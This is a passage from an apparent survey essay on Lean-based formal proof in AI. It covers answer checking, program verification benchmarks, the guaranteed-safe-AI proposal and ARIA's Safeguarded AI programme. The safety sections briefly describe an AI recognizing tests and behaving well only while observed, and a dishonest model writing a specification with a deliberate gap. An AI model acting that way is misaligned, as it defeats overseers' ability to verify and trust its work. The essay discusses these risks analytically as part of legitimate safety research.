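The full method did about as well as training on known answers, without using any. Averaged over the three models, the proof check added only 0.8 points to the majority vote, while the fallback added another 1.3. When training instead rewarded the majority answer even after its proof had failed, two of the three models scored zero on a set of hard competition problems.

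Only 84.5% of the answers the Lean pipeline accepted were correct, though this was higher than the language-model judge's 75.9%. Chen and colleagues trace the pipeline's errors to the steps before the proof, such as translation. The pipeline also missed 12% of the correct answers, while the judge missed 4%. Missing more correct answers in return for accepting fewer wrong ones is probably worthwhile in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a mistake, while missing a correct one mostly wastes an example.

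### Rewarding single steps

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so it would be useful to check each step. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested rewarding a model for writing a Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning on logic problems. The model earned the reward only 13.8% of the time on one set of problems and 4.4% on another. The few proofs that compiled were usually a single automatic command, with little resemblance to the reasoning they were supposed to check. The model ended up less accurate, and its reasoning less sound, than when training rewarded only final answers. The paper's own method instead asks for structured intermediate steps in a format between prose and Lean.

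Lean's logic can also be the wrong one for the task. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) proposes Lean as a source of rewards for steps in rule-based puzzles. On a sample of 187 questions, Lean's results matched 99.0% of the "true" labels but only 36.6% of the "false" ones. The puzzles follow a closed-world rule, under which anything that doesn't follow from the stated facts counts as false. If the facts say only that Tom is a pet and that all cats are pets, the puzzle's answer to "Tom is a cat" is "false". Lean can prove neither the claim nor its negation, because the facts don't settle whether Tom is a cat.

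Much everyday reasoning is closed-world too. For example, an airline treats someone who isn't on the passenger list as not booked. Formalizing this inference requires an extra axiom that the list is complete. The paper suggests adding one, but someone then has to know that the axiom is true.

### Keeping the answer with a proof

Proof checking can also filter a model's answers after training. *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024) translates each candidate answer into a formal statement and tries to prove each one separately. If the translation is accurate, only a correct answer can be proved.

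Checking answers in Lean can be worse than not checking them when the translator is weak. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the method on a standard set of 500 problems with a 7-billion-parameter translator. Lean proved some answer for 28% of the problems. When the team read a sample of the proved statements, they judged about 43% faithful to the original. The rest were true but irrelevant, or trivial statements of the form X = X. At those rates, Lean proved a faithful statement for about one problem in eight.

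The most common answer, chosen without Lean, was right 91.0% of the time. A filter that chose a proved answer when there was one, and the most common answer otherwise, was right 89.1% of the time. The filter lowered accuracy when it overruled the majority. Suppose 20 of 32 attempts answer 3/4 and two answer 1/2, and 1/2 is proved in Lean but 3/4 is neither proved nor disproved. The most likely explanation is that the problem was translated into Lean incorrectly. The filter's answer was right 96% of the time when most attempts had given a proved answer, and 20% when few had.

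A failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the translator, the library or the time limit may be at fault. Bourigault and colleagues therefore let their system decline to answer when too few attempts have a proof. With the weak translator, it answered about 21% of the problems and got 93% of those right. A rule that used the model's own confidence instead of Lean answered 89% and got 97% of those right. With a translator built for provers, the Lean system answered about 48% at 98% accuracy. On problems this easy, even a good filter gains little accuracy over counting votes.

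### Checking the translation as well

*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets much better results by adding two language-model judges. One model solves the problem in ordinary language, and a second writes the problem and the answer as a Lean statement. The first judge rejects the statement if it drops a condition, changes a number or assumes the conclusion. A prover then attempts a proof, using the informal solution as its plan. If Lean rejects the proof, the second judge decides whether the error is in the mathematics or the code, and sends the problem back to the appropriate step.

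In one example, the first solution gave π⁷ when the correct value was π⁶. The resulting statement was false, so no repair to the Lean code could have produced a proof. The judge sent the problem back to the model that had written the solution.

Magenta solved all 93 problems from three recent competitions with each of four solving models. The smallest model, K2-Horizon-7B, solved 74.2% of them on its own. With Magenta, it also solved all six IMO 2026 problems.

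These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The models without Magenta got one attempt per problem, while Magenta could keep trying. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.9% in one attempt without Lean. The small model also had help from much bigger ones, including Leanstral 1.5, a prover with 119 billion parameters. Some of the improvement may come from the bigger models' mathematical ability, and the experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of checking.

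Removing the first judge gives cleaner evidence. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American competition, the system with the judge returned 19 proved answers, all correct. Its open-weight translator needs up to 120 tries on some problems, which probably explains why this run fell short of 30. Without the judge, the system returned 11 proved answers, and five were wrong even though Lean had accepted all 11 proofs. Leang and colleagues call the system's output a "soft certificate" because a learned model judges whether the statement has the right meaning.

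Feedback helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2026, fresh attempts without feedback solved 29 problems, and attempts with feedback solved 30. On the IMO problems, feedback raised the number solved from one to all six.

### What a filter costs

Producing a proof takes far more computation than producing an answer. In Magenta, Leanstral made around 300 internal calls on a typical AIME problem and up to 3,000 on the hardest. If each call took two seconds, a typical problem would take about ten minutes and the hardest up to 100 minutes. That wait is acceptable for a research question but too long for most conversations.

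Lin and colleagues reduced the computation by considering all the candidate answers at once. Their prover receives a statement with a blank where the answer goes, picks the candidates it predicts are provable, and tries to write one proof that works for them. It matched the accuracy of separate proofs with 16,400 output tokens per problem instead of 104,700, and it cut Lean's running time by more than half.

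The joint method also chose better answers. With a very small solving model, majority voting was right on 52.9% of 630 problems, separate proofs raised this to 55.6%, and the joint method raised it to 59.8%. One reason is that the prover can propose its own whole-number or decimal answers, which helps because all eight of the small model's answers were wrong on a third of the problems. But the translator in this experiment was GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model that could presumably have solved most of the problems itself. Somebody who only wants the right answer would do better to ask that model directly, though the filter makes sense for somebody who also needs a proof.

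### Calling a prover as a tool

Translation is less of an obstacle when the larger task already produces precise claims. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) combined three Google DeepMind systems for a task of this kind. One of them, AlphaEvolve, writes programs that build mathematical objects, scores the results automatically, and makes new programs by changing the best ones. The team gave it 67 problems. According to the summary in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several.

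A score covers only the cases the program has run, so a construction might work for every size up to 50 and fail at 51. AlphaEvolve could sometimes turn its finite results into a formula for all sizes, and such a formula needs a proof. AlphaProof and the reasoning model Deep Think were included to supply proofs and further ideas. Scoring is quick enough to use throughout the search, where the system may try thousands of candidates. Proof takes more work, so it is kept for the few claims that remain after scoring. This approach only works for problems where a program can score an attempt.

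By 2026 one general model could fill several of these roles. Anthropic reports that Claude often formalizes a new result while still proving it. Claude appears to use the partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations. This is the company's impression and is not backed by measurement, but it is consistent with how Lean's errors help provers.

Specialized provers can still be useful as tools. For *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unfinished proofs from 78 real Lean projects. An agent running on Gemini Flash, a general model, completed the most, but specialized provers, other general models and even a fixed list of standard tactics each completed some proofs that it missed. An agent that can call several of these should therefore do better than any one alone, and trying a list of tactics takes almost no compute.

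### Sharing lemmas between agents

An agent that proves a useful lemma normally doesn't share it, so the next agent has to prove it again. A shared store of lemmas avoids this. The best-documented one is Prove2Me (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the platform used for Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

An agent submits a formal statement, with a description in ordinary language and a list of the definitions it needs. Nobody can change the statement afterwards. Any agent can then submit a proof of that statement or of its negation. An agent can also submit a sketch that derives a hard theorem from smaller lemmas, and any unproved lemmas become tasks for others. When agents edit one shared set of files instead, their changes conflict.

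Anyone with an agent can submit statements, so many may be false or meaningless. The platform limits what people have to read. Each project, or "mission", has a small core of its main theorem, the definitions behind it and a few milestone lemmas, and the person who proposes the mission must confirm each of these separately. To help people who don't know Lean, a second agent that sees only the formal code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares this translation with the source. For one statement about an Erdős problem, the translation showed that two sets didn't have to be related and that n could be 0.

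Nobody audits the remaining lemmas. In the Fermat run, Anthropic says, people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The main theorem is still safe, because Lean has checked that the lemmas together prove it, however odd some of them may be. But someone who later searches the store may find a lemma by its description, only to discover that the code proves something else. Lean will reject any false conclusion, but that person will have wasted time. Reuse is also limited because each theorem belongs to one version of Lean and Mathlib, and the platform keeps the versions separate.

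The Fermat run is the best evidence that such a store helps. The agents had failed without it, and the finished proof used all but about 800 of the 30,300 theorems they proved, so little of that work was wasted. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, concludes that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. One success after some failures is not enough to support that conclusion, since nobody has run the same model on the same theorem with and without the store while keeping everything else fixed.

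Other stores have fewer results so far. According to Product Hunt's *TheoremDB.org*, TheoremDB also keeps failed attempts, so that the next researcher can avoid them or continue from where they stopped. This is sensible because most attempts in a search fail, but the listing includes no results. A project called unsorry, listed on Reservoir, relies least on people. Agents take an open goal from the store and prove it, and software rechecks the proof and merges it automatically. Rechecking ensures the proofs are valid, but it doesn't show that the lemmas are worth having.

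### Does the skill carry over to other fields?

Szegedy's argument depends on formal proofs teaching general reasoning, not only on proof checkers being useful. If mathematical reasoning is general reasoning, a model trained on formal proofs should improve at other tasks, and by more than it would from the same amount of ordinary mathematics or code.

JURY-RL credits training for "verifiable correctness" with teaching transferable skills, but its results on tests outside mathematics are mixed. The largest of its three models averaged 40.1% on these tests after training with the proof check, compared with 38.3% after training on known answers. Nearly two thirds of that difference comes from one general-knowledge test, and the two smaller models did slightly worse with the proof check than with known answers. All three models practised on ordinary word problems and never wrote a formal proof,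 and Lean only influenced their rewards.

Practice on mathematics seemed to help with code, whichever reward the team used. The largest model's score on a test of predicting what programs do rose from 27.4% to 53.7% after training on known answers to mathematical problems, and to 54.4% with the proof check. Some of this gain may come from learning to present answers properly. Formal checking can't be the main cause, since known answers gave nearly the same increase.

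*SynLogic* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. It trained one copy of a model on 17,000 mathematical problems, and another on the same number of mathematical problems mixed with 17,000 automatically checked logic puzzles. After the same number of training steps, the two copies were about equally good at mathematics, although the second had seen fewer mathematical problems. The second was also nearly 10 points better on a separate test of logical reasoning. Puzzles can apparently replace some mathematical problems without making the model worse at mathematics, which suggests that puzzles and mathematics share some skills. But the puzzles weren't formal proofs, and the extra ability was in logic, which the puzzles trained.

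The claim that formal proof teaches general reasoning is still untested. A direct test would train three copies of one model with equal computing power, one on Lean proofs, one on informal mathematics and one on code, and then compare them in fields such as medicine or law. None of these experiments did this. The failed attempt to reward full Lean proofs is weak evidence against transfer, since that model got worse even at the logic problems it was practising on, but it wrote so little valid Lean that it can hardly have learned much from it. Developers also have less reason to care about the claim now that general models reason well after other kinds of training.

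### A reusable checker that needs a translator

Lean stays the same from one use of these systems to the next, while the model that does the reasoning varies. Anthropic describes the model behind the Fermat proof as general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. When Leang and colleagues replaced both the specialized translator and the specialized prover with GPT-5.6 Sol, Magenta still solved every problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at translation, producing an acceptable statement on the first try for 66% of AIME problems, compared with 42% for the specialized translator. The specialized prover was more dependable, finding a proof in the first round for 42% of problems, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its proofs were about half as long. However, it made so many internal calls that it wasn't clearly cheaper to run. The specialized prover is useful for one job, but it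 is some way from the reasoning engine Szegedy had in mind.

In June 2026, Kung and colleagues reported giving Gemini 3.1 Pro correct informal proofs of olympiad problems to translate into Lean. It solved no more of the problems in 128 attempts than when it had to find the proofs itself. Its difficulty was in writing the proofs in Lean rather than in the mathematics, so a better reasoner would not have helped. LEAP's results showed that Lean's feedback and a way to split up the work did help.

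That supports half of Szegedy's forecast. Formal mathematics has given other AI systems a reusable checker, but general models do the reasoning. Outside mathematics, the checker is only as useful as the translation it receives, which usually comes from a learned model. Bourigault and colleagues met their stricter statistical guarantee on the error rate in none of 20 random divisions of the data with a weak translator, and in 17 with a better one.

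Translation is still hard even for mathematics that experts have already formalized. Khaitan (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, collected 4,076 examples of how Lean versions depart from their sources, for instance by changing a definition or strengthening an assumption. Training a model on such examples raised the share of its statements that fully agreed with the experts' versions from 30% to 39%, and the share of complete proofs from 11% to 20%. Some of the other statements may be acceptable too, since a theorem can have more than one faithful translation. These projects had an expert version to compare with, but a contract or a medical guideline usually has none, so a person would have to read the formal statement and decide whether it has the intended meaning.

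## Proofs about software and about AI systems

Software is the natural place to try formal proof outside mathematics, because a programming language already gives every program an exact meaning. Szegedy expected his system to move on to verified programs eventually. As of late 2026, AI systems can often produce the specification, the code and the proof for small programs. Guarantees about AI systems themselves are much harder to prove, because someone first has to describe the world and define harm precisely.

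### A sorting function

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in order. This function meets the specification:

```lean
def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

`lazySort` ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a later one. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so the kernel accepts the proof.

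The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input:

```lean
def IsSort (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` means one list is a rearrangement of the other, so each number must appear equally often in both. Without that requirement, a function that turned [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] would pass.

Insertion sort meets the full specification. It takes the first number off the list, sorts the rest, and inserts the number before the first element that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already sorted. If the function sorts every list of n numbers correctly, it also sorts every list of n + 1, because inserting a number this way keeps the list sorted and loses none of its elements.

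Even the full specification leaves out speed. A function that tried every possible order until it found the right one would also meet the specification, but it could be far too slow even for 20 different numbers, which have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders.

### What proof cost before AI

The standard example of a verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). According to the team's retrospective, cited in Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the engineers spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 times as many lines of proof as of C code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof for 7,500 verified lines of C. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools.

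Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers in a US military research programme, including attacks on a manned helicopter. But few projects could afford this kind of verification. An older document from Trustworthy Systems puts the cost of verified, high-assurance systems at $200 to $400 per line of critical code. At that price, a million lines would cost $200 million to $400 million.

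The original seL4 proof, presented in *seL4*, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the compiled program behaves as the C code specifies. This removes the need to trust the compiler, but the hardware must still be assumed correct.

### Langley's experiments

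In July 2026, the programmer Adam Langley tested how much of this work language models could take over. He wrote a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a widely used compression format, and asked several models to prove properties of one part of the decoder.

That part builds a table of states that the decoder moves through. Each state stands for a symbol and specifies how many bits the decoder must read to find the next state. Common symbols get more states than rare ones. In Langley's 16-state example, the symbol B has five states. From these, the decoder can move to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15 respectively, so each next state can be reached from exactly one of B's states.

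The official description of the format includes three sample tables, which Langley used as tests. The models proved four properties of every table the function can produce:

1. The table has the right size.
2. Each symbol has the number of states that its probability calls for.
3. Every move leads to a state that exists.
4. For each symbol that can occur, exactly one of its states leads to any given next state.

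Several models could do this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change some of the code to make it easier to reason about. Langley confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs and that none contained a `sorry`.

The four properties are not a complete specification. Swapping two rows of the table, one for A and one for B, would leave all four true, but the decoder would misread real files because the format fixes which symbol belongs to which state. Tests against the three sample tables could catch this mistake, so they are still useful alongside the proofs.

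The experiment was also small, and the decoder ran ten times slower than the standard one. Langley tried to solve the speed problem by proving that fast assembly code was equivalent to the Lean version, but neither he nor the models could do this for anything larger than tiny functions.

He went further in November. Langley (2026), in *Proof automation in a language*, describes an experimental programming language that requires a proof for every arithmetic operation that might overflow, every list index that might be out of range, and every promise a function makes. His example is a parser for tags, the short labels in a standard binary data format. Its specification has two parts:

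- If the parser returns a tag, the bytes it read are exactly the encoding of that tag.
- If it returns an error, the input at that point doesn't begin with the encoding of any valid tag.

The second part does the same job as `Perm` in the sorting example. Without it, a parser that rejected everything would pass.

This small parser produced 149 statements to prove. The system first tries automatic solvers, then Lean's own automation, and calls a language model only if both fail. Once Langley had written the specification, a model needed about 30 minutes to get the parser working. He estimates that a model would write an ordinary Go version in under ten seconds, though that version would probably accept malformed input that the verified parser rejects.

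Rechecking a medium-sized program from scratch can take several hours, even when all the proofs already exist. Users also have to trust the part of the compiler that turns the program into statements for Lean and the part that turns it into machine code.

### Benchmarks for program proofs

Scores on program-verification benchmarks have risen very quickly. Ganguly and colleagues collected earlier results and compared them with those of their own system, EasyProver, in October 2026:

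| Benchmark | Tasks | Best specialized prover in earlier tests | Goedel-Code-Prover, early 2026 | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 24.3% | 68.8% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 25.5% | 54.0% | 79.0% of the 143 it could run |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 23.4% | 62.3% | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 3.0% | — | 99.5% |

The earlier provers had 128 attempts per task, except on NTP4VC, where they had eight. Goedel-Code-Prover, which breaks goals into lemmas, had 32, and EasyProver had one run. EasyProver's developers didn't test the same model without their software, so nobody knows how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the software.

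The last column, unlike the two before it, also counts refutations. On NTP4VC, EasyProver proved 588 statements and showed that nine were false. The commercial prover Aristotle had earlier proved 160 of the VERINA tasks and refuted another 23, so about one task in eight was wrong as written. People prepared the VERINA benchmark with care, so ordinary specifications are unlikely to be more accurate.

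### Harder tests on translated code

Because these benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test called AEGIS from programming puzzles on the website LeetCode:

1. An AI agent solves a puzzle in the programming language Rust, and the solution has to pass the existing tests.
2. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust program into Lean.
3. Both versions run on the same inputs, and the pipeline keeps the program only if the outputs match. Of 2,356 puzzles, 2,045 got this far.
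4. A second agent writes formal statements about the Lean version.
5. EasyProver tries to prove or refute each one, without being able to change it.

EasyProver's overall success rate was 52.7%, but the rate varied widely with the type of statement and the difficulty of the puzzle. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases, such as an empty input, but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which state the conditions a function's inputs must meet and the conditions its result will then meet. It proved 66.7% of statements about easy puzzles and 37.6% of those about hard ones.

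Much of the difficulty comes from details that a mathematician would ignore. A whole number in Rust has a maximum size, so each addition needs a proof that it can't overflow. Each loop needs a proof that it ends. The longest successful proof file, which was automatically generated, has 1,167 lines for a 55-line program, about the same ratio of proof to code as in seL4.

In one of the puzzles, the program has to sort the values at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. EasyProver proved a theorem about this program in a 336-line file, but the theorem is only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length, not that anything is sorted. EasyProver couldn't prove within 30 minutes even that another program, a merge sort, always finishes without an error.

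The 52.7% is therefore the share of individual claims that EasyProver proved, and many of these claims are much weaker than a claim that the program is correct. The programs are also simpler than most production software. The pipeline leaves out hash tables and any program that keeps information between calls.

### Who writes the specifications

Langley wrote his parser's specification himself and can judge whether it matches what he meant. In AEGIS, an AI agent writes the statements, and filters remove duplicates and trivial claims. No expert has to annotate the tasks, so it is easy to produce thousands of them. This is fine for a test or a training set, where a weak but true statement does little harm, but it would be a poor way to certify software that people depend on.

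As with mistranslated theorems, a refutation can show that a specification is false, but not that it is too weak. One remedy would be to try proving the same specification for a deliberately bad program. If a specification for a sorting function also holds for `lazySort`, it needs strengthening. AI could do a lot of this, but someone still has to recognize that the program is bad.

Most of a working application may have no specification. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site, with a database and login system, that Claude Code wrote almost entirely in Lean. The site passes the official tests for such sites, but its developer proved only a few properties. Lean can't check the C libraries that the site calls, and code that no theorem covers is only as reliable as its tests. The developer adds that people need to read even the parts that have proofs.

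Work on more important software has begun. Signal Shot, which Lean FRO (2026) calls a "public moonshot", aims to verify the protocol of the messaging service Signal and its Rust code. Signal is taking part, and the project will use Aeneas, AI and Lean's automation. AI has already helped verify one program that many people rely on, the Lean proof checker con-leche, though under close expert supervision.

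### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this approach from programs to what AI systems do in the world. Szegedy is one of the authors. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
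- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In a simple version, the system may take an action a only after the verifier has proved that

P(harm | a, w) ≤ δ for every w in W.

W is the set of world models that people consider plausible, the specification defines "harm", and δ is the highest acceptable risk. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order would produce a sequence only if there is a proof that the risk of it helping to create a pathogen is below the limit. As in Morph's "trustless alignment", the AI system that proposes the action can be a complete black box.

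Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably has a low accident rate under the same conditions. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the old record would then be misleading. A capable AI system might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts.

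Their own examples show how much the difficulty varies:

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program from C to Rust | Both programs behave the same, and the new one lacks certain security flaws | Which inputs can occur, and what an attacker can do |
| Screening DNA orders | Reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins | How molecular structure relates to disease |
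| Diagnosing patients | Precise diagnoses and effective treatment | The human body and its environment |

AEGIS already does something close to the first task. The specification for the third task restates the goal of medicine, and the world model would have to contain most of human biology.

The proposal relies on Szegedy's loop to supply the prover. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to train the prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would learn little about the outside world and have less scope to seek power. But the strongest provers of 2026 are general models trained on text about nearly everything. Although their proofs still don't have to be taken on trust, the models lack the safety that narrow training was supposed to provide.

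### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build this is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Dalrymple designed. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI agents. ARIA promised guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Test projects were to cover areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, and ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organization to develop the machine learning.

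ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund. ARIA instead put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models.

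The programme later cancelled the second phase of its physical-world projects and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that powerful models with dangerous uses had become openly available, which the original plan had assumed might not happen. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that countries now seem less likely to agree in time that powerful AI must work behind a gatekeeper. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects' targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents.

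ARIA never ran the full experiment, so this doesn't prove that the original idea failed. The first-phase projects continued, including one that modelled pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry. But better AI made ARIA's plans more ambitious for software and, for now, less ambitious for the physical world, as one would expect if proofs had become easy to produce while world models were still hard to build.

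Some guarantees require very little modeling of the outside world. *Containment Verification* (2026) treats the AI as a component that may return any action and proves that the software around it still keeps the actions within set limits.

### Proofs about neural networks

Proving something about a neural network itself is harder than checking its output. Many networks consist largely of units that pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise return zero. For any fixed pattern of active units, the network is a linear formula that a solver can check easily. But each unit can be active or inactive, so n units have up to 2^n patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Practical methods rule out many patterns at once, but the number left can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

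Another approach is to look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. Suppose a controller should return a tank to its target temperature, and each adjustment halves the deviation x. Let V(x) = x². After one step, V is (x/2)² = x²/4, a quarter of its previous value, so the deviation shrinks towards zero from any starting point. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. When the controller is a neural network, V can also be a neural network. Training then finds a candidate V, and a checker must confirm that it falls everywhere in the relevant range.

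Ammann hopes that such certificates will work where a direct proof is infeasible, for example to show that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. She presents this as a promising approach for the programme to develop, so it is still some way from routine use.

Large language models are hard to verify because of their size, and also because nobody has an exact definition of "never gives harmful advice", as there is for stability. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on countless facts about the world. One could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that needs a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having AI write ordinary software for the same task and proving things about that software instead of the network. This makes sense for a thermostat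 or a firewall, but it is hard to imagine for a general assistant.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The most basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the physical world is too complicated to model accurately. Physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the details of human cells. An accurate and understandable model of human behavior would itself be a major achievement in AI.

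Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose there is a proof that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001, this guarantees only about 37% over 1,000 steps. Raising that to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. The formula accounts for uncertainty, but a long-term guarantee is worth little unless the model is very accurate, and somebody has to estimate ε from evidence.

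For human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This avoids having to predict people, but it can rule out useful actions. For example, a household robot that hands someone a kitchen knife can't be proved safe in every case, because the person might hurt someone with it.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, and that if it can, good world models must be possible. This is a strong reply to the claim that such models can't exist, but it doesn't show that people could read and check them, since the dangerous system's model might exist only inside a neural network. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, and a model good enough to find one may be far from good enough to rule out every harmful outcome.

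Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public could challenge them. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, and it holds even if the resulting guarantee is weak.

### Harm, hardware and other gaps

Harm is also hard to define. People disagree about borderline cases, and a simple substitute can fail once a powerful system optimizes for it. A hospital that measured harm by the number of complaints could improve its score by making it harder to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and propose starting with narrow requirements that are easier to state, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. They also note, correctly, that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system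 should do, but a rough statement does less damage if the result isn't presented as a guarantee.

A proof also covers only what its assumptions describe. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proposed answer is to verify the hardware as well, from sensors and memory chips upwards, and to monitor the system while it runs. If observations stop matching the world model, a simpler backup takes over. The backup must itself be safe, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for instance, would be dangerous. These measures make unexpected failures less likely and less harmful, but each relies on its own assumptions.

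### Where stronger provers help

Stronger provers mainly remove the labour that made seL4 so expensive. They may also make verified software easier to maintain. The seL4 engineers had to organize their proofs carefully so that a code change wouldn't break too many of them, and Langley suggests that this organization may matter much less if a model can simply prove everything again. The AEGIS results suggest that provers still fall short on realistic code. But earlier specialized provers scored at most 3% on NTP4VC and a newer system scored 99.5%, so this gap may close soon. Better provers only partly solve the engineering problems of checking time and slow programs.

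Provers can also help people write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI look for cases where two proposed specifications give different answers, so that people can see what they are choosing between. A prover might show that, according to a given model, a power-grid controller keeps the yearly risk of a blackout below one in a million. Engineers would still have to test the model against the real grid, and someone with the authority would have to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Ammann's programme funds research on how the people affected could take part in such decisions.

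If AI also drafts the specifications and world models, its trustworthiness matters again. A sound kernel will reject a dishonest model's invalid proof, but the model could write a specification with a deliberate gap and then correctly prove that its program meets it. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and lists how far people can rely on AI in this work as an open question.

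## What experts forecast and what happened

Many people besides Szegedy have put dates or probabilities on progress in machine mathematics. Most of the forecasts below were too cautious, some by more than twenty years, but a few predicted progress too early. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems that ask for a final answer, not a proof.

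| Made | Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Christian Szegedy | When will machines match people at proving theorems? | By about 2030 | Met for given statements by 2026 |
| 2020 | A skeptic on the Agda mailing list | When will there be powerful provers for algebra? | In 20 to 40 years | By 2026 |
| 2021 | Forecasters on the platform Hypermind | Best score on MATH by 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
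| Early 2022 | Paul Christiano; Eliezer Yudkowsky | Will an AI win Olympiad gold in 2022–2025? | 8%; at least 16% | Yes, July 2025 |
| 2022 | Tournament experts; superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6%; 2.3% | Yes, July 2025 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose them | Even odds by 2045 | Proving yes, choosing not shown |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Solve a famous open problem without human input | Even odds by 2050 | September 2026 |
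| 2024 or earlier | Founders of Harmonic, an AI company | Olympiad win; Navier–Stokes; Riemann hypothesis | 2024; 2026; 2029 | 2025; 2026; 2026 |
| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | When might AI solve a Millennium problem? | In about a year and a half | September 2026, by OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Daniel Litt | Will AI write top-journal papers by itself by 2030? | 3 to 1 against | Open, but Litt expects to lose |
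| 2025 | Expert panel; superforecasters | Will AI solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2030? | 20.4%; 20.5% | Proofs exist, prize rules not yet met |
| 2025 | Victor Taelin, a programmer | Artificial general intelligence in 2026 | More likely than not | Not by early December |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | When might people and AI prove the Riemann hypothesis? | By 2050 | November 2026 |

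People remember striking misses better than dull successes, so a list like this can't show how often experts are wrong. The surveys and tournaments are better evidence than the individual guesses because their organisers fixed the questions in advance and reported everyone's answers.

### Szegedy's two data points

In 2020, Szegedy predicted that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). He extrapolated from chess, where computers surpassed people in the 1990s, and go, where they did so in the 2010s. Listeners took the forecast for a joke because it rested on only two data points. It has held up better than most, and the paper calls it conservative.

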